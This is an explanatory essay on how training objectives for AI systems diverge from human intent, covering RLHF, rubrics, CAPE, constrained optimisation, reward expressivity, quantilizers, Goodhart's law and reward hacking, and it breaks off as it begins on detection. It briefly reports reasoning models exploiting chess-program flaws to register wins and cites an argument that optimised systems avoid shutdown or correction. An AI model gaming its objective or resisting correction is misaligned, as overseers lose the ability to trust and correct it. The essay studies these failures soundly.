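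Ball cites research in which annotators disagreed on 30 to 50 per cent of subtle comparisons, and calls this a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. That seems too strong, because some disagreement is noise that averages out over many raters. When people want different things, a written rule does not remove the disagreement either, because whoever writes it has to take a side.

The training algorithm can also add a preference that no rater expressed. Ball reports that Fatemi and colleagues found this in PPO, an algorithm often used in RLHF. When an answer earns a negative reward, PPO's loss spreads the penalty over the answer's length, so training favours longer bad answers.

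### Principles and rubrics

AI companies also describe in prose how their models should behave, as in two public documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and later training uses comparisons made by a model instead of by people. A model's interpretation of the principles therefore shapes the learner. When Ball had different models write such critiques, they agreed only 67 per cent of the time. Narrower principles helped in Ball's tests, where models trained with principles written for their task broke its rules in 7.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10.1 per cent for models trained with 16 general principles.

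Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, proposes borrowing terms from law, because courts have worked out what they mean in thousands of cases. For example, an adviser with a fiduciary duty has to put the client's interests first. Nay tested whether language models could recognise this duty in situations taken from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time was right in 78 per cent of cases, its predecessor in 73 per cent, and a model from 2020 in 27 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Current models are far stronger, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise the duty in a court case, not that it would honour it with a client's money.

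A *rubric* leaves less to interpretation because it describes each grade separately. For reasoning, the lowest grade might be "contains errors that invalidate the conclusion". In Ball's procedure, experts grade 500 to 1,000 outputs, and the rubric is rewritten if their agreement (kappa) does not exceed 0.7. A model then learns to give the grades and point to specific faults, and a second model checks that those faults exist. This check reduced how often the grader reported nonexistent faults from 19 per cent to 4 per cent. Of Ball's three rubrics, the one for correct code reached an agreement of only 0.68, just below the 0.7 threshold.

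Rubrics worked well for mathematical proofs in 2025, when DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained with a proof grader, scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the Putnam competition for university students. Proofs suit rubrics because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. A rubric for comfortable braking would have to define its grades without such agreement.

### Machine-checkable policies and CAPE

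Sometimes a program can do the checking. DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers in mathematics and for code that passed automatic checks. This training requires a known answer for each exercise that a rule can compare with the model's. Ball cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3 per cent of mathematical problems and 45.4 per cent of complex questions from several fields had such an answer.

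CAPE, Ball's method from December 2025, checks conditions instead of answers. A hospital might require that every drug a model recommends is on its approved list. Someone writes this condition once, in a small programming language in which every check finishes and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model that is being trained answers a prompt.
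2. Another language model, the *extractor*, converts the answer into a structured list of its claims, calculations, citations and so on.
3. The policy checks the list. If the answer fails, the system corrects it, for instance by replacing 7.1 with 7.095, and checks it again.
4. The model trains on the answers that passed, including the corrected ones.

The learner never receives a score. CAPE in effect turns a policy back into labelled examples, and the policy takes over the labeller's job.

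When policies conflict, CAPE ranks factual correctness first, then safety and organisational rules, then preferences about structure. It settles conflicts within a rank by priority number, and ties by the alphabetical order of the policies' names. People still have to use judgement to assign the ranks, although Ball says that this procedure removes all judgement calls. For example, Ball ranks correct arithmetic above the protection of personal data, and a hospital might well want the opposite.

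Ball tested CAPE on a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers. The table gives the percentage of outputs that broke a policy.

| Training | Calculator use | Code safety | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.4 | 38.2 | 35.7 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 10.2 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| DPO on the policies' verdicts | 4.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| CAPE with an open-weight extractor | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
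| CAPE with a frontier extractor | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

On average, violations fell from 13.1 per cent with ordinary DPO to 2.5 per cent with the best version of CAPE, a cut of 81 per cent. Ball's summary gives this cut as the result for six domains, but the average covers only the three in the table. In the other three (arguments, proofs and code correctness), trained grader models scored the outputs from 0 to 1. CAPE raised the score for arguments from 0.62 under DPO to 0.83, with similar gains in the other two. The same kind of model supplied the training signal, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that such graders score highly.

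The extractor's quality seems to matter at least as much as the correction step. Ball credits the corrections with much of the improvement because DPO on the same verdicts still left an average violation rate of 5.8 per cent, but CAPE with the open-weight extractor did hardly better, at 5.6 per cent. The big improvement appears only with Claude Opus 4.5 as the extractor. Ball developed the method and produced all these figures, so they need an independent test.

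Ball also warns that a model may learn to game the policies, and recommends combining them with human preferences. When ordinary DPO followed CAPE, violations rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.9 per cent, while the model's win rate in comparisons rose from 56.1 to 63.7 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each violation matters, and a training objective has to include that judgment in some form.

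### Weights and limits

The braking system poses the same problem. Suppose detector A misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians and brakes needlessly 6 per cent of the time, while detector B misses 2 per cent and brakes needlessly 1 per cent of the time. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The simplest way to compare the detectors is a weighted sum, in which a miss counts w times as much as a needless stop:

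> cost of A = 0.5w + 6
>
> cost of B = 2w + 1

A has the lower loss only if 1.5w is more than 5, which means w is more than about 3.33. Most people would say that missing a pedestrian is much worse than 3.33 needless stops, and would choose A.

However, the sum adds a percentage of scenes with a pedestrian to a percentage of scenes without one, so w is the number of needless stops that count as much as one miss only if the two kinds of scene are equally common. Suppose a person is in the way in one scene out of 1,000. In a million scenes, A misses 5 people and B misses 20, but A stops needlessly 59,940 times and B only 9,990 times. A therefore avoids 15 misses but makes 49,950 extra stops, or 3,330 for each miss avoided. An engineer who trains on realistic traffic and sets w to 100, thinking this very cautious, will get B, because 100 is below 3,330.

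A limit avoids the need for an exchange rate. If a detector may miss at most 1 per cent of pedestrians, B is ruled out and A is selected, however common pedestrians are. A limit can also select a detector that no weight would. Suppose detector C misses 0.9 per cent of pedestrians and brakes needlessly 5 per cent of the time. It meets the limit and brakes needlessly less often than A, so it is selected instead. But in the weighted sum, C beats A only if w is below 2.5, and beats B only if w is above 3.64.

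*Constrained optimisation* uses such limits during training instead of applying them to finished detectors. If N(θ) is the rate of needless stops and M(θ) the miss rate, the task is to

> minimise N(θ), subject to M(θ) ≤ 1%

A common way to do this is to minimise

> N(θ) + λ (M(θ) − 1%)

where the weight λ changes during training. The procedure raises λ while the detector exceeds the limit, and lowers it, though never below zero, when there is room to spare. People state the limit, which they can discuss with an approval authority, and the procedure looks for the weight. It does not always succeed, because at any moment it is still minimising a weighted sum. If A, B and C were the only possible detectors, it would swing between A and B and never settle on C.

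*Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (Mackey, Luo and Eban, 2018) notes that many measures people use when one class is rare can be written in this constrained form. An example is precision at K, the share of correct answers among the K cases a model ranks highest.

A limit on the miss rate is hard to train against directly, because the rate changes in jumps as pictures switch from found to missed. Training has to use a smoother substitute, and a detector can meet the limit on the substitute but exceed it on the road. The limit may also be impossible to meet. Misses below the limit carry no penalty, so training would let the miss rate rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent to avoid a handful of needless stops. For the braking system, it therefore makes sense to combine a firm limit on misses with a weight on the misses that remain.

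### What a reward can express

Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that a reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received over time. In practice, this reward is nearly always a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no such reward. One of their examples has two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. The good policies are therefore 12 (action 1 in the first state and 2 in the second) and 21, while 11 and 22 are bad. Take the simplest case, in which the actions do not affect which state comes next. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two actions contribute to the total reward in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ what they contribute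 in the second. Then

> both good policies together: (x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁)
>
> both bad policies together: (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂)

These sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can make both good policies score higher than the bad ones. For a similar reason, a reward that depends only on the current square and move cannot express the requirement "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The system may choose any direction but must then keep to it, and such a reward cannot reflect the earlier choice.

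The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the direction of the last move, a reward for repeating it is easy to write. Likewise, a rule that the car must not brake hard twice within ten seconds requires a record of when it last braked hard. Adding memory gives the system more states to learn about.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a description of the environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. Because the tasks were random, this is weak evidence of how often the problem affects tasks that people care about. Another result matters more in practice: a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any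 single reward working in both. A designer who doesn't know where the system will be used may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, so the domain assumptions matter for the reward as well as for the tests.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), including lotteries over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

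- *Completeness*: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third option does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t.

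The first four are the classical conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for describing preferences with a utility function u. With the fifth, the utility of a history h that follows an event t breaks down into

> u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r is a Markov reward. The converse also holds, so if a goal breaks any of the conditions, no such reward captures it. The two-state task breaks the fifth. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds conditions for deciding directly whether a reward can express a given ranking of policies.

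Some goals that sound sensible violate these conditions. Someone who refuses any risk to a pedestrian for the sake of a smoother ride violates continuity, because for them no lottery between a smooth ride and a collision is as good as a jerky ride. Few people live by this, since a car that accepted no risk for convenience could never be driven. Bowling and colleagues show that limits can also violate independence. With the detectors above, a limit of 1 per cent on misses favours A over B. Suppose that half the fleet uses a very cautious detector that misses nobody but brakes needlessly 20 per cent of the time. If the other half uses A, the whole fleet misses 0.25 per cent and brakes needlessly 13 per cent of the time. If it uses B, the fleet misses 1 per cent and brakes needlessly 10.5 per cent of the time. Both fleets meet the limit, so the one with B is now better because it has less needless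 braking.

No reward can reproduce that reversal, but the limit is at fault rather than the reward. The limit applied to the fleet's average, so cautious cars offset dangerous ones, and people in front of the dangerous cars were left unprotected. A limit on each car would have ruled out B in both comparisons.

Even if a suitable reward exists, people may not recognise it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) model a person who expects certain behaviour, expressed as limits on how often the system visits certain states, and chooses a reward that seems likely to produce it. In their example, a machine can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the machine press the wrong switch. The example depends on rewarding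 the press itself, because the machine cannot act once it has reached an end state. A reward for reaching the safe state would have worked despite the confusion, which is a good reason to reward results instead of actions where a sensor can detect the result.

### Reaching a level and stopping

All the objectives so far involve maximising or minimising some quantity. This is risky if the quantity is only a proxy, since proxies tend to fail under strong optimisation. An alternative is to require only enough of the quantity. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in the 1950s, when he described how people accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

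Nay imagines an automatic financial adviser whose client wants a comfortable retirement. Told to maximise her expected wealth, the adviser gambles. To use invented figures, it prefers a 10 per cent chance of 10 million, worth 1 million on average, to a certain 600,000, even though the gamble will probably leave her with nothing. The designers then tell it to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum. It stops gambling, but the client becomes rich only on paper, with assets she cannot sell without ruining their price. Setting a minimum does not correct the proxy, which still counts wealth she cannot spend.

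The new instruction is also still to maximise, so an adviser with a 99 per cent chance of reaching the minimum would have a reason to do almost anything for the last 1 per cent. A true satisficer would accept any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance, including reckless ones, because its rule gives it no reason to avoid them.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to fill this gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, a range of ordinary behaviour such as recorded human driving. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 equally likely manoeuvres and q = 0.1, it picks one of the best 100.

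This limits the harm from anything the score leaves out. A quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely to choose an action as the base distribution is. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, it follows that

> expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If one of the 1,000 manoeuvres would cause a crash, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most 1 per cent. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score.

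The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and a crash in one manoeuvre out of 100 would still be a disaster. If the car quantilizes three decisions in a row separately, the factor of 10 can grow to 1,000. A very small q also weakens the guarantee, because the quantilizer then optimises almost as hard as a maximiser. The method also rules out behaviour better than anything in the base distribution, which is a serious drawback for emergency braking, where the system is meant to react faster than people do. RLHF often uses a looser version of the same idea by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

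*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a range on each of several measures. To use invented figures, the *aspiration set* for a braking controller might allow an average deceleration of 2 to 3 metres per second squared in ordinary stops and an average gap of 1 to 2 metres in front of a waiting person. The agent uses a model of its surroundings to calculate a policy whose expected totals fall within the set. It never combines the measures into one number, because people specify the acceptable trade-offs when they define the set.

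This avoids the exchange rate, but the set constrains only expected values. A controller that stopped 3 metres away half the time and touched the person's coat the other half would average 1.5 metres, well within the range. If the model of the surroundings has the wrong value for tyre grip, the calculated average will be wrong too. Somebody also has to specify how the agent should choose among the policies that qualify. Such a set may still be useful for comfort, where there is little to gain beyond a certain point. But whoever chooses the set will have to measure stops in physical units, because scores fitted to passengers' comparisons have no zero point and so cannot show where "enough" begins.

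## Why objectives written in advance come apart from the need

Any training objective for the braking system will differ somewhat from what people want the car to do. Organisations are notorious for making a similar mistake with people, which Kenton and colleagues describe with a phrase from a 1975 paper by Kerr, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". Many differences between the objective and what people want are harmless, but others begin to matter only once the system gets good at its objective. These are hard to catch because the system's scores keep improving.

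### Three errors of writing

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards by what the writer got wrong.

*Misweighting* means the objective covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. This was the mistake of the engineer who treated one miss as being as bad as 100 needless stops and still ended up with the detector that missed more people.

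In an *ontological* error, the writer uses the wrong stand-in for a concept. Pan and colleagues give the example of congestion, which a city could measure by long journey times or by low average speed. The braking system's designer might measure danger by how close the car comes to a person. A car that passes at walking pace half a metre away would then count as more dangerous than one that passes at 50 km/h a metre away.

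A measure has an error of *scope* when it covers only some of the places or times that matter. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into side streets. If the manufacturer counts collisions only at marked crossings, a change that prevents two collisions there and causes five elsewhere looks like an improvement.

The categories overlap, since leaving something out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues class a reward for pandemic policy that ignores political costs as an ontological error, but one could equally call it a misweighting. The distinction still helps in finding the fault, because adjusting weights will never repair a measure that leaves out most of the road. A mistake in the written objective does not always lead to bad behaviour. Only five of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did so.

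### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective omits something a person cares about. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the world can supply only a limited amount of them together. A robot receives a fixed proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps improving the world according to that proxy for as long as it can.

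Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the robot had settled while some of an omitted attribute was left. It could then reduce that attribute a little and use what this frees to increase one that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not settled.

For example, a team might have ten units of computing time to divide, with a units for recognising adults and b for recognising children. The true value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on a group helps less than the one before. The proxy includes only √a.

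| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to a = 5, raising the proxy also raises the true value, so a team that checked here would conclude that the proxy works. The true value then falls by only about 0.02 from a = 5 to a = 6, which is easy to overlook, but by 0.84 in the last step, from a = 9 to a = 10.

The loss depends on diminishing returns, or on costs that rise as the system pushes one attribute further. Omitting an attribute from the proxy is not enough to cause it. If the true value were a + b, for example, it would stay at 10 however the team divided the units. If it were 2a + b, the proxy would lead to the best division.

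Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two more conditions, the true value can fall below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, b cannot go below zero, so the true value falls no lower than 3.16. Suppose instead that b can become negative, like a debt, and that the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), with a and b still adding up to 10. The true value is then about −0.01 at a = 5, −7.4 at a = 12 and −148 at a = 15, while the proxy, −e^(−a), rises by less than 0.01 between a = 5 and a = 15.

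"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best division is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the system maximizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, those two reach about 7.07 each and the other two fall to zero, so the true value is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the true value rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

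### Unhackable proxies

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the need but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rare such proxies are. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward. In other words, switching from one policy to the other is an improvement by one reward and a step back by the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may treat two policies as equal when one of them is really better.

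"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. When the rooms differ in value, whether a proxy can safely ignore the differences depends on their size. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, although the two rooms are worth only 2.5 to the owner and the kitchen is worth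 3.

All this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If the set of policies includes a region in which every action probability can shift slightly in any direction, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward has one direction in which it increases fastest. Unless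 the two directions coincide, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that leave little to chance, are considered, because both sets contain such a region.

The result does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. On a finite set, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as the policies do not all behave the same. Some infinite sets also allow such a proxy. However, the proxy may still be hard to find or complicated to write down.

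The definition is demanding, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". It counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable, for instance, because solving climate change would leave the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the definition clearly too restrictive and starts instead from proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their definition, such a proxy is hackable if

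> J(policy that is best by the proxy) < J(reference policy)

where J is now the true reward. For the braking system, the reference could be last year's detector. A new detector that is only slightly worse than the best possible one would not count as a case of hacking, but one that hits more people than last year's would. This is closer to what a manufacturer wants to know, although it depends on choosing a sensible reference.

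### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. It now usually reads, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which helps but will not find the best players. Measurement noise has a similar effect. Suppose 100 detectors all truly miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, and a team tests each on 1,000 encounters. There is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one detector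 misses three pedestrians or fewer. If one does, the team will pick it and report a miss rate of 0.3 per cent or better, though it is no better than the rest. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four to deal with, since a team can adjust for the luck or test the winner again on new encounters.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the proxy and the need were correlated. Drivers who stop further from a crossing may well hit fewer people, but a controller that maximised this distance would stop 100 metres away, and the drivers behind it would start to overtake. The correlation can break down abruptly, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers this kind of Goodhart harder to anticipate.

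*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the need share a cause, but improving the proxy does not help meet the need. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with chat assistants. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, attentive drivers brake gently and have few collisions, but training a car to brake gently does not make it better at noticing hazards.

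In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes. For example, a supplier might collect pictures just like those in test set A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a trained system that manipulates its own proxy, and judges the models of 2022 too weak to do this. Later models have come closer. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) cite an experiment in which reasoning models were told to win against a chess program and often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

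These four mechanisms explain how a proxy fails but not how badly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount (the tail of the error).

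To see why the tail matters, suppose one candidate detector in 1,000 has learned to recognise a watermark that happens to appear on the test pictures with pedestrians. The watermark raises a candidate's score by more than the few points that separate the others, so a candidate that uses it will score highest. A team that chooses the highest scorer from 10 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of picking such a detector. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 the team is almost certain to pick one. The extra searching is useless if detectors that rely on the watermark are about average on the road, and harmful if they are worse.

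Further searching can also keep improving the results. If there are no watermarks but one candidate in 1,000 is outstanding, a larger search is more likely to find it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls such cases *benign*. It also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true quality, because the two are often linked. For example, if a detector relies on a watermark, training is less likely to teach it what people look like.

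### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who does it. A complete contract would set out what that person earns for every action in every situation, but people hardly ever write one. Some situations do not occur to them, others would take too long to spell out, and some involve facts that a court could not verify. They also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or are content to let a court decide.

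Most of these reasons apply to rewards as well. The designers of the braking system cannot think of every object that might appear on a road, and they have no sensor for how frightened a pedestrian is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward rather than treat each gap as a mistake. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, because nobody can go through every output a model might produce.

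Human contracts are incomplete too, but they still work because shared understanding, courts and social norms fill the gaps. If someone agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars, both sides understand that the peas must not be rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later encounters a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same terms would walk around the vase, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

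They want systems that can work out what norms require in a given case, because they think building a fixed list of norms into machines is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter. A language model can often supply the term about the vase because it has learned from text that reflects many human norms, while a pedestrian detector has only its pictures and labels to learn from. Even a model that knows the norm doesn't face the penalties a worker would for ignoring it, unless its training includes something similar.

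Contract theory also suggests, less obviously, that it can be better to reward a measurable task less when other important tasks are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this from Holmström and Milgrom, who explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary: paying by test results would draw effort away from things that are hard to test, such as creative problem-solving. Designers of a self-driving car face the same problem if they can easily reward speed but have only a rough measure of courtesy to other drivers. A strong reward for speed would outweigh the rough measure of courtesy, so a weaker one may produce better driving overall.

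Unlike a human worker, who arrives with interests of her own, a machine gets its objective from its designer, so in principle their aims should match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises as soon as the written reward differs from the designer's real aim, because the machine then earns a high reward at the designer's expense.

### When the difference does harm

If gaps are unavoidable, it matters a great deal which of them are dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a condition. Let G_S(π) be a policy's score by the specified criterion and G_H(π) its value by the human one. The two can differ everywhere and still lead to the same choice. If G_S = 3G_H + 7, for instance, every number is different but the ranking is not. The criterion has a defect that matters only if

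> at least one policy that maximises G_S is unacceptable by the human criteria

Even then the system may never choose that policy, since another safeguard may block it or training may not find it.

Whether a proxy is hackable does not determine whether the cleaning robot will do what its owner needs. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the proxy is hackable, but a robot with time for all three rooms will clean them all, as the owner wants. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot never chooses at random. But a robot can get the highest possible score on that proxy by cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, so an owner who needs a clean kitchen may not get one.

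The same condition applies to the ten units of computing time. Suppose any result with a true value of at least 4 is acceptable, which covers every division from a = 1 to a = 9. The proxy has its maximum at a = 10, so it is defective. But if the detector for adults could not use more than nine units, the maximum would be at a = 9 and the same proxy would be acceptable. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on what the system can do, and a hardware upgrade can make a safe proxy unsafe even if the proxy stays the same.

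Sienicki and Sienicki also show that scoring errors cause only a small loss if they are small for every available policy. If each score is within ε of the policy's true value, the highest-scoring policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the worst case, the best policy's score is ε too low and the chosen policy's score is ε too high.

The error has to be small for every behaviour, but a team can measure it only on behaviour it has seen. Optimisation leads to behaviour the team has not seen, where the error may be much larger. An error can also look small because people compare it with the wrong quantity. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system receives a large reward M for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a small reward for a stage on the way to the goal, and by staying at that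 stage the system can receive M/20 per step on average. That looks small next to M, but the system can receive M only once in a long while. To use invented figures, if M is 1,000 and each return to the goal takes 10,000 steps, reaching the goal yields about 0.1 per step and staying at the earlier stage yields 50.

### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues think that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how far they optimise, by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent. They argue that training never fully achieves its objective, because models are finite, data are limited and the search stops before it finds the best solution. They also argue that the objective never fully captures what the developer intended. Given these gaps, the results on tails imply that strong optimisation might do harm. Developers would need a formula for the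 true goal to know in advance whether it will, but they use a proxy because they lack that formula. Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation of capable agents to lead to a loss of human control, since a system that avoids being switched off or corrected can usually score higher.

Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. As they acknowledge, the proofs about tails cover only particular families of distributions, and their description of the harmful form as a "plausible default" is an informed guess. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal. The first gap also partly weakens the argument, because a system that falls short of its objective may never reach the extremes where the proxy is worst. However, nobody should rely on this as a safety margin, because nobody chose how far short the system falls.

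The main disagreement is over how much follows from the lack of a formula. Nobody can write an equation for a safe crossing, but reviewers can watch 300 encounters and say which ones went badly. They can repeat this during training and stop the training if the score rises while they judge more encounters to have gone badly. This works for failures that are fairly common and happen in a simulator. It works less well for failures that occur once in a million trips, and for systems whose work people cannot judge. The argument for a limit set in advance is strongest in these last two cases, particularly if a single failure would be irreversible.

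A limit can help even if nobody knows where the best stopping point is. In the example with ten units, a team that starts at a = 2 ends up no worse off if it stops anywhere up to a = 8. But the team has to know something about the curve to choose such a limit. Stopping too soon is also harmful, because a detector trained too little misses people it could have learned to detect.

Skalse and colleagues also recommend restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, as quantilizers do, and checking a system trained on a learned reward before anyone uses it. This seems more useful for the braking system than a general limit on training.

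### Which assumptions hold in practice

The theorems apply only as far as their assumptions do, and a real system usually meets some of them. For the braking system, the position is roughly this:

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something that people care about | Yes. The detector's loss has no term for age, injury or fright. |
| The attributes compete | Often. A lower confidence threshold means fewer misses and more needless stops, but a better camera can improve both. |
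| The system can reduce what the objective omits | Yes, for anything that depends on how the car drives. |
| Nobody changes the objective | Only between revisions. |
| Optimisation continues to the maximum | Not in one training run. Years of keeping whichever version scores best come closer. |
| Behaviour can shift slightly in any direction | Approximately, during training. Not when the manufacturer picks from three finished detectors. |
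| Very large errors in the score are more common than very large differences in quality | Unknown until somebody looks for them. |

The first three rows are enough to expect some loss, but they don't show how large it will be. The unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem is a mathematical limit that no car will reach, but a finite loss such as a collision is still serious.

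A chat assistant trained with a reward model fits the theorems about hackable rewards more closely. It normally picks its words partly at random, so its behaviour can shift slightly in many directions. Its reward is also an estimate learned from a limited number of comparisons. Its developers should assume that the reward is hackable, and they need experiments to learn whether training will find the behaviour that exploits it.

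## Detecting a system that exploits its objective

Exploiting a fault in the objective raises a system's training score, so engineers also score the system on a measure that is closer to what they need and hidden from the system. If the training score rises and the second score does not, the system may be gaming its specification. Researchers often call this "reward hacking", even when the objective is to pass tests or follow instructions and there is no reward in the technical sense.

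### Visible and hidden scores

If V is the score on the visible measure and H the score on the hidden one, the quantity to watch is

> gap = V − H

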